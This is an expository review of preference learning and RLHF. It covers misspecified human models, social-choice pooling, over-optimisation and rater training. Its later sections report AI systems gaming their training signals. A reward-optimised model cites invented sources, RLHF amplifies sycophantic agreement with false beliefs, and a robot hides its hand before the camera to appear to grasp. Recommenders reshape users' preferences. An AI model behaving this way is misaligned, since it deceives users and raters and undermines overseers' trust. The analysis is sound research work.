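Every model of how people choose is somewhat wrong, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. The proof applies when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car. For any dataset, it constructs a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. For example, she might be far more likely to turn the wheel by almost exactly 10.37 degrees than by 10.36 or 10.38.

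Nobody behaves like that, and Hong and colleagues show that a smoothness condition rules it out. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further must never make her choose vanilla more often. Under the precise version of this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model,

where c measures how sharply the probabilities of her actions respond to the reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound. If c is small, because her behaviour is much the same under very different rewards, even a good model of her may give poor results.

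The researchers tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank steadily. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is identifiable, so it doesn't cover the ambiguities described in the previous section. It also does little to help Susan's robot, because a model with one weight for shirts is not close to her behaviour.

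Large errors in the model do seriously distort the inferred preferences. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various biases and found that a learner which assumed people made only random mistakes inferred their rewards very badly. In many cases the learner did much better if it knew the type of bias, such as short-sightedness, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

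### More flexible models and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add what the model lacks, such as the four-row table for shirts in Susan's CP-net. The amount of data needed then depends mainly on how many parents each attribute may have, as with any CP-net. Kitch and Shah's method doesn't require choosing a formula, but its error bound shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of examples and d is the number of criteria. With the six criteria in the hotel ratings, halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data. If the true relationship is linear, the method does nearly as well as linear regression.

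For choices among separate items, a learner can keep the ranking and drop the formula for the probabilities. It might assume only that if A ranks above B, then A beats any third item at least as often as B does. Kitch and Shah cite earlier work by Nihar Shah and colleagues showing that the error in the estimated probabilities shrinks at the same rate as under a model like Bradley–Terry. But the learner loses the scores, which provide a simple measure of how strongly the chooser prefers one item to another.

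Allowing cycles requires more data. LORI, the method with several ordered reward functions described earlier, can represent some of them. A learner that makes no assumptions can't use transitivity to infer one preference from others, so it must estimate a separate probability for every pair. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, compared with 99 differences in score under Bradley–Terry. By the bound used earlier, estimating one probability to within 5 percentage points takes about 740 answers, so estimating all of them would take more than 3.6 million.

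Even a complete table may not provide a ranking, because the preferences can form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes an approach called Nash learning, which instead looks for a mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any other option or mixture. If one option beats all the others, the method picks it. Otherwise it picks at random, with probabilities that keep any alternative from winning more than half the time.

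Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. The balanced mixture picks B 57% of the time, A 29% and C only 14%. If all pairs are equally common in the data, Bradley–Terry ranks C first, because C wins the most comparisons. The two methods favour different options, and the choices don't show which method is right. A program that answers the same question many times could give each answer as often as the mixture picks it, but someone buying a single laptop would have to choose by random draw.

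## What happens when the choices of many people are pooled?

Learners usually fit one set of scores to many people's answers, because few people answer enough questions to have a model of their own. When those people disagree, the fitting method determines how much each person's preferences count, which makes it a voting rule even if its designers didn't intend one.

### Scores as votes

Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A learner compares every pair equally often, asking a random person each time. A beats each of the other options 60% of the time, and B always beats C. A therefore wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.3 above A and predict that B beats A 58% of the time, although most people rank A first.

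When every pair is equally common, the scores always rank the options in the same order as their win shares. As explained earlier, maximum likelihood makes each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must have won more often. Ranking options by wins is called the Borda count, a voting rule that, in an election with three candidates, gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. A hundred people with the rankings above would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40.

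*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same example with five people's favourite colours and calls the result counterintuitive. The result can be defended on the grounds that B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. The influence of C is harder to defend. B comes first only because everyone prefers it to C. If the learner never asks about C, A wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and gets the higher score.

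The result can therefore depend on which options the learner happens to include. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally large groups that disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising a third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the learned order of the first two, even with unlimited data.

People can also gain by lying. If the 60% who rank A first pretend to prefer C to B, B's win share falls from 70% to 40% and A comes first.

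An option that beats every other by a majority, as A does here, is called a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the standard method finds the Condorcet winner if the pooled choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, but can miss it otherwise. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that the method follows the majority if a single evaluator labels each pair.

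Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 40% of people rank the options A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking agrees with all three. Bradley–Terry ranks B first, although 65% prefer A to B.

### Hidden context

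Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat disagreement between people as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who answered, which instructions they followed, or what mood they were in. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model combines all these influences by Borda count when every pair of options is compared equally often.

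In their main example, a chatbot helps students apply to American universities. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. Showing the information is then worth 1.2 per user on average, but 80% of the answers are against it, so the model learns to leave it out.

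The learned order matches the order of average values if the hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the order of average values in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

Their proposed test for hidden context replaces each option's single score with a distribution of scores. One version learns a mean and a variance for each option, and another learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. They then calculate

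r² = variance of the mean scores across options / (that variance + average variance within an option).

A value near 1 means the visible features explain almost all the variation in scores. The researchers tried this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², score levels |
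|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of the test detected the mixture. But an r² of 0.53 indicates a mixture in one version and a single criterion in the other, so r² is informative only when compared with the r² of a similar model trained on purer data. A low r² also can't be used to identify the hidden context.

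### Disagreement, noise and hidden types

When people split evenly between two answers, half may always prefer one and half the other, everyone may be choosing at random, or everyone may think the answers equally good and pick one only because they have to. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases. The distinction matters because a developer might give each group its own model if their preferences differ, average out the noise if people are choosing at random, and ask a better question if they think the answers equally good.

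Asking the same people again helps distinguish lasting disagreement from random choice. Two random people will disagree 50% of the time if half the people always prefer one answer and half the other, or if everyone chooses at random. But only when they choose at random will people also disagree with their own earlier answers 50% of the time. Letting people decline to choose shows when they consider the answers tied. This comparison assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent apart from their lasting preferences, so people who remember their last answer will seem to have firmer preferences than they do.

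Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether a learner can discover what types of annotator there are if each annotator compares only one pair of answers. Suppose half of the annotators value long, medium and short answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half have the opposite values. They then split evenly on every pair, exactly as they would if nobody cared about length, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart however many annotators there are.

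Asking each annotator to pick one answer out of three distinguishes annotators with opposite preferences from indifferent ones. Under Luce's rule, annotators who like long answers pick the long one 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. Pooling their choices with those of an equal number of annotators who have the opposite preference gives shares of 44%, 12% and 44%, whereas indifferent annotators would pick each answer a third of the time.

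Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 paper by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. Choices from three or more options determine how common each type is if everyone follows Luce's rule and scores options by a weighted sum of known features. The options must also vary enough in every feature, the options people see must not depend on their type, and extreme weights must be rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution. Even then, the choices don't determine which type a particular annotator belongs to.

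Pairwise comparisons can also be enough if each person answers many of them. The learner needs at least as many different pairs per person as there are features, along with how often the person picks each option in each pair. Reward models for language use so many features that this is rarely practical.

### How much satisfaction pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss in satisfaction from pooling by a method's distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. They assume that each person gives every option a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to β times these values. A larger β means more consistent choices.

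Some loss is provably unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5, and about 20% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority picks A over another option 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, so A is chosen about half the time overall. All other pairs also split evenly, so the learner cannot distinguish A from the rest, even though A is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08. This happens because the Bradley–Terry formula flattens out for large differences in value. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it shifts each person's choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.

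In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so average satisfaction may be only 40% of what was possible. Nash learning, the method described earlier that looks for an unbeaten mixture of options, achieves this bound exactly. The Borda count does worse, with a distortion between 2.5 and 6.4 for β = 5.

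The gap can widen when developers train a language model, because they usually limit how far it can move from its original behaviour. This limit may rule out the best options, leaving options whose scores depend mostly on comparisons with the ones ruled out. The distortion of the standard method can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper bound if the two options in each pair are not drawn independently. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under this limit. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how large the losses are in practice.

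### Voting axioms

Voting theorists also judge rules by whether they satisfy basic conditions, or axioms. One axiom, pairwise majority consistency, requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. The scores in the 60–40 example violate this axiom because they give the ranking B, A, C, while the majorities give A, B, C. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that this can happen even when every pair is compared equally often.

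Another axiom, Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers option A to option B, A gets the higher score. Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies this if each option can have any score and every pair is compared equally often. When everyone prefers A to B, A beats every third option at least as often as B does, so A wins a larger share of its comparisons and gets the higher score.

The guarantee no longer holds if the model scores options by a weighted sum of features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains a counterexample from the 2024 paper. One group of voters wants the sum of two features to be high, and another wants the first feature to be low. For suitable group sizes and options, the best fit gives a positive weight to the first feature and almost none to the second. Both groups prefer an option at (−0.01, 0.02) to one at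 (0, 0), because its sum is higher and its first feature is lower, but the model gives it the lower score. The two options are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely affects the fit.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem can persist if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. They also show that weighted sums regain Pareto optimality in an idealised case where the differences between compared options are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Majority consistency can still fail in that case.

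This failure can matter even though large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters, as when a developer has answers judged for helpfulness and for toxicity. A few principles can easily agree, and the combined model might then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

### Combining CP-nets

If a learner already has a CP-net for each person, it can look for one network that represents the group. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) defines the best network as the one with the fewest disagreements over swaps, summed over all the people. For each swap, the majority's preference gives the fewest disagreements.

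A group's pooled preferences can take far more space to write down than those of its members. Suppose three computer buyers are choosing between yellow and black, and the first buyer's preference depends on the type of computer, the second's on the drive and the third's on the screen size. Each buyer's preference fits in a table with two rows, but the majority's preference depends on all three attributes and needs eight rows. With 21 buyers whose colour preferences each depend on a different attribute, the majority's table needs about 2.1 million rows. No algorithm can always find the best network for the group in polynomial time, because that network may be exponentially larger than the ones it combines.

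One shortcut is to use, for each attribute, the table of the person who disagrees least with everyone else. Ali and colleagues prove that this produces at most 4/3 of the minimum number of disagreements if no attribute has more than one parent in anyone's network, which includes all tree-shaped networks. The example of the three buyers shows that this bound is tight. There are eight colour swaps, one for each combination of the other attributes. The first buyer's table disagrees with each of the other two on four swaps, for a total of eight disagreements, while the eight-row table has six. If attributes can have more parents, the shortcut is only guaranteed to produce at most twice the minimum.

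The guarantee concerns only the total number of disagreements over swaps, so it doesn't protect minorities or cover trade-offs between attributes. Taking tables from different people can also create a cycle in the combined network, which may make its preferences inconsistent.

Other methods leave the individual networks as they are. One collects a vote from every network for each question, which means storing and searching all of them. Another holds a vote on one attribute at a time, starting with the parent attributes. Ali and colleagues note that the second method can lead to paradoxes unless everyone's network has the same graph.

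### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to train a separate model for each type of annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by alternating between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and training a language model for each type. They tested the method on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each answered one question. With choices from three options, the models predicted the preferences of the opposite personalities correctly 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% for pairwise choices. Models trained on many answers with known personalities reached 76% and 77%, so the method recovered only a small part of the difference. A choice from three options contains more information than a choice from two, which may explain some of the gain over pairwise choices.

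Using group models also requires knowing which group a new user belongs to, as the tests on car buyers showed. When this is unknown, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the models into one that minimises the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is how much worse off it is than with its own model. In a test with simulated annotators based on opinion polls in four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single model trained in the usual way. The number of groups is a guess, and real preferences probably vary continuously.

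Learning a distribution of scores for each answer doesn't require sorting people into groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues rank answers by the low end of each distribution, which penalises answers that score badly under some hidden context. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious version of the score-level model. The cautious version was 66% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the standard model. But this caution can count against an answer that a minority badly needs and others mildly dislike.

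*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps a single score but changes how the learner fits it. The paper shows that, for normally distributed feature differences, the usual method gives less weight to people with stronger preferences, because their answers vary less. The alternative method chooses scores to agree with as many individual answers as possible, ignoring the size of the score differences. If people's values are distributed symmetrically around the average, this recovers the order of average values. In simulations based on real users, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of pairs to 8%.

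The symmetry assumption fails when a minority cares much more than the majority. In an example from the same paper, 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The usual method picks the majority's option even though the other is better on average. The sign estimator also picks the majority's option, because it wins more than half of the comparisons.

Developers can also choose a voting rule explicitly. Nash learning corresponds to a rule called maximal lotteries. This rule always picks A in the 60–40 example. In the three-group cycle, it picks A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%. But with only two options, it also follows the majority, however strongly the minority feels.

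Every rule for pooling preferences is open to some objection. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to reward learning. Under this theorem, any rule that always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks two options regardless of what people think of a third must give one person all the power. The Borda count violates the third condition, and maximal lotteries don't produce a ranking. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that elections and reward learning differ in ways that affect how such theorems apply. For instance, a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared.

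### Is averaging a defect?

Critics of pooled scores disagree about what should replace them. *Jackpot!* objects that the Borda count can override the majority. Aouad and colleagues and Gölz and colleagues object that the scores don't maximise average satisfaction. Chidambaram and colleagues worry that a single model neglects minorities, but maximising average satisfaction could neglect them too.

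Shirali and colleagues defend the average but not the Borda count. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Borda ranks medium summaries first, though long and short ones are both better on average. They also argue that a single shared model can be better than personal ones when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

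Their argument for the average is that choices reveal each group's scores only up to an added constant. Such constants can change which option has the highest minimum score across groups, but not which has the highest average. Regret also avoids the problem, because the constants cancel when each group is compared with its own best outcome. But averaging still requires a common unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, that unit depends on how often people make mistakes, so someone who answers carefully seems to care more than someone who answers carelessly.

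Siththaranjan and colleagues are more ambivalent about Borda. It gives little weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need grants, but the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Whether B is a good compromise in the 60–40 example depends on how much the majority values it. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0. If the 60% value B at 0.9, B averages 0.94 and A averages 0.6. If they value B at 0.1, B averages 0.46, and A is better. When people choose without mistakes, their comparisons are the same in both cases.

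## How do these errors affect AI systems trained on human choices?

If a shop misjudges a customer's taste, it shows her the wrong laptop and she scrolls past it. An error in a reward model can do more damage, because developers use the model to train another system. Training pushes that system toward whatever answers score highest, including those that score highly only because of the reward model's errors.

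### From comparisons to training

Raheja and Pochhi describe three steps in the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then ask people to choose between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model to the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they adjust the language model to maximise

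average score − β × divergence from the original model.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, and β sets how heavily the training penalises departures from the original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

This formula can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose the reward model scores an answer 0.5 too high. In a comparison with an equally good answer, it predicts that people choose the overrated answer 62% of the time instead of 50%, an error that is easy to overlook. But if β is 0.1, the same error multiplies the odds that the trained model gives this answer by e⁵, or about 148.

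Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model by running the same formula backwards. If a trained model is the ideal solution for some set of scores, then each answer's score must equal β × ln(new probability / original probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given question. The constant cancels when two answers are compared, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

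P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln(new A / original A) − ln(new B / original B))).

DPO adjusts the language model directly until this formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For example, if training doubles the probability of answer A, halves that of answer B, and β is 1, the formula predicts that people choose A over B 80% of the time.

Like standard RLHF, DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also tends to overfit when choices are one-sided. If A wins every recorded comparison with B, widening the gap between their implied rewards always improves the fit. And because DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, it can miss good answers outside that set. In standard RLHF, the language model produces new answers during training, but the reward model has to score them without having been trained on comparisons of similar answers.

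### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose that 1% of a language model's answers cite an invented source. The quality of the other answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores these answers with perfect accuracy. The answers with invented sources have a quality of −2, but the reward model gives them a score of 5 because they look well researched. The reward model still ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, since few pairs include an answer with an invented source.

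The developer now uses a simple form of optimisation called best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers generated | Chance of keeping an invented source | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

The reward model is useful for choosing among ten answers, but when it chooses among a thousand, it almost always selects one with an invented source. The average score of the selected answers is nevertheless at its highest. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

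The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimisation as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this depends on the kind of error in the learned reward. Scores that are all too high by the same amount do no harm, however strong the optimisation. Errors that favour particular answers are harmful, especially when those answers are rare in the comparison data but become common as the system is optimised.

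### How large the effect is

In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues found that true quality first rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from the original model and later stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how this depends on the number of comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people to judge pairs of answers, and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these judgements. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, used the small models to pick the best answer from sets of up to 8,192, and used the large model's scores to measure the true quality of the picks.

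The best quality each small model could achieve grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97–99% of the variation when the judgements contained no noise. If the gain were exactly proportional to this square root, 500 times as much data would raise the gain by only about 40%. Gains diminish because optimisation resembles picking the best of a random sample. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it.

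Aouad and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that the divergence a developer allows should grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Allowing less wastes information, and allowing more risks over-optimisation. The formula still explained about 95–96% of the variation when noise changed a third of the judgements, though a plain logarithm fitted equally well for the smallest reward model.

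Developers can also collect new comparisons as the system changes, so that people judge the answers it now gives. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole process four times with small models and simulated raters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

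Both experiments treated the simulated rater's judgement as the truth, so they measured only the harm from learning that judgement imperfectly. Real people's judgements can themselves be wrong.

### Learning to please the rater

In research on language models, sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common. Suppose a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the original model agrees 20% of the time. If all agreeing answers score 0.5 more than all correcting ones and β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², and the model then agrees 65% of the time. If agreeing answers score 0.5 less, the rate falls to 3%. If the original model never agreed, training would not make it start.

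To see which case is more common, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A language model then wrote 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the researchers scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher for about 30–40%. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher, and less common on the others.

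The bias comes at least partly from people. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that if shared mistakes are a major cause, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers.

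Checking whether raters agree with each other won't reveal a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may have the same bias, and they will then agree on the wrong answer.

Reward models also add their own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how often reward models and people prefer an answer after a single feature changes. They differed most on vagueness and jargon, where the models' miscalibration was more than 50%, compared with about 15% for well-structured layout. On flattery and agreement, the models' preferences were similar to people's. Fitting human choices more closely could therefore reduce the models' preference for vague answers, but it would preserve much of their preference for agreement.

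The evidence on whether people prefer longer answers is mixed. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected answers 940, a difference of less than 2%. Even a weak bias may matter after optimisation, because a system can make its answers much longer than any in the data.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer and tended to score worse on the criteria most important for safety. This was true for both short and long case descriptions. The models gave many more inaccurate and harmful answers to longer cases, but they rarely became more cautious, for example by referring the case to someone else.

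*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how far optimisation can push a confident style. After a legal reasoning model was trained against a flawed score, its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, and an index of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Rewarding the wrong features can have this effect whether the error comes from raters or from the design of the score.

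Raters sometimes cannot see the facts they need to judge a system's behaviour. In 2017 OpenAI described training a simulated robot to grasp an object, using people's judgements of video clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters wanted the robot to grasp the object, and they chose the clips in which it seemed to. The error came from treating their judgements about the video as judgements about what had happened. A second camera angle would have helped more than extra comparisons, however many were collected.

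### When the system changes what people want

So far we have assumed that the chooser's preferences stay the same while the system learns them, but a recommender system that optimises for clicks may change them. Suppose a viewer values an evening of documentaries at 5 and one of short videos at 4. After a month of mostly short videos, she values them at 9 and documentaries at 3, and she clicks far more often. The system now satisfies her new preferences better than it could have satisfied her old ones, but by her old preferences the month was a change for the worse.

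*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that platforms have effects of this general kind. An experiment on 689,003 Facebook users altered what appeared in their feeds and shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who deactivated Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies measured mood, opinion and behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence that platforms change what people want.

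If preferences can shift, developers have to decide which ones count. Kanwal and Tran describe an analysis by Carroll and colleagues, who show that existing methods make this decision implicitly. Systems that imitate people favour the preferences those people had at the start, RLHF favours the judgements people make afterwards, and recommenders favour whatever engages people at the moment. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might come to have. If the viewer would otherwise watch documentaries, this rule forbids showing her the clips, because they are worse than doing nothing by her old preferences. But the rule is so strict that in practice it would often forbid any action.

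Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how a system may change people, which apply while it tries to improve their well-being:

- It should not set a person's immediate wants against her goals, identity and values.
- She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
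- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The constraints partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A system could meet the second constraint by changing the viewer until she approved of the change, so the third has to limit how much the system changes her. It limits how far her preferences at each moment can differ from those she would have had under some baseline, and it also limits the sum of these differences. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each difference to control the speed of change, but as written it controls only the distance from the baseline, so a system could move her all the way to the limit in a single day.

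The baseline is also hard to choose. For a recommender it might be no recommendations, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor. If the viewer is already addicted to gambling, a limit on changing her preferences could prevent the system from helping her. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that users of their framework must make such judgements themselves, and they have not tested it in experiments. Users would need to infer her preferences at several levels and over time, even though choices often don't provide enough information to identify even one fixed set of preferences.

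### Training and questioning the raters

Developers can try to get people to answer in the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare clips of a vehicle in a delivery game. The vehicle lost a point for every move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People might judge a clip by its total reward or by its regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best ones. A detour to pick up coins can score well on total reward but badly on regret.

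The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other:

- They displayed each clip's total reward or regret, with about 40 people in each group. Both groups moved clearly towards the standard on display. This method is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would have no need to learn the reward.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two, with ten people in each group. Both groups again moved clearly towards the standard they had learned. When people then judged clips from a different game, the training still worked for total reward but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them.
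- They changed only the question, with nine people in each group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards total reward. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect.

The learned rewards were usually better when people's answers fitted the learner's assumptions more closely, but not always. People trained to judge by total reward gave answers that fitted those assumptions better than untrained people's did, yet the learner did worse with them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity described earlier, in which comparisons of total reward can leave the goal undetermined. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to steer people towards a third standard, based on expected outcomes, moved them significantly towards regret instead.

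Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check the results in the game because they had taught everyone what each event was worth. A developer who trains raters to judge a chatbot has no known values to check against. If the raters learn to consider only whether an answer is immediately helpful, their choices will become more consistent and easier to predict, but some of what they care about will no longer appear in the data. Better agreement between the raters and the model would then hide this error.

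### Letting people correct the inference

Another remedy is to show people what the learner has inferred and let them edit it. Suppose a student chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she wanted smaller classes, not a name earlier in the alphabet, but a standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to supply this common sense. The language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into a short list of dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. The learner then explains someone's choices using only these dimensions.

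The researchers tested the method in two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices. Some people only made choices, while others also saw up to three inferences after each choice and could keep each one, remove it, or change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the learner was not trained on.

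| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Readable dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the option to keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding the option to change them on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains are statistically significant, but the small loss is not. The first row compares the readable dimensions with an equal number of random ones, which are easy to beat. The readable dimensions also did at least as well as the dimensions that capture the most variation between options, so using readable dimensions didn't reduce accuracy.

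People also preferred the profiles that used their edits, even the film profiles from the keep-or-remove version, whose predictions were no better. This finding by Wojtowicz and colleagues gives developers a reason not to rely on approval alone. A description of someone's taste can be appealing without being accurate, and a system trained to produce descriptions that people endorse could learn to flatter them.

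The method may also be harder to apply to chatbots. Ten dimensions captured 47% as much variation as the best possible ten for films, but 15 dimensions captured only 14% as much as the best possible 15 for language models' answers. The researchers did not test those 15 dimensions on people.

### Are preferences the right target?

Defenders of preference learning think most of these failures call for better models of preferences. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principles that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences and learn them from behaviour. They object that it is usually unclear which values lie behind the learned rewards. Their method takes a list of values and learns how far each action serves each value and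 how heavily each person weighs each value. Developers could then inspect and correct the weights. So far they have tested the method only in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network based on Shanghai's.

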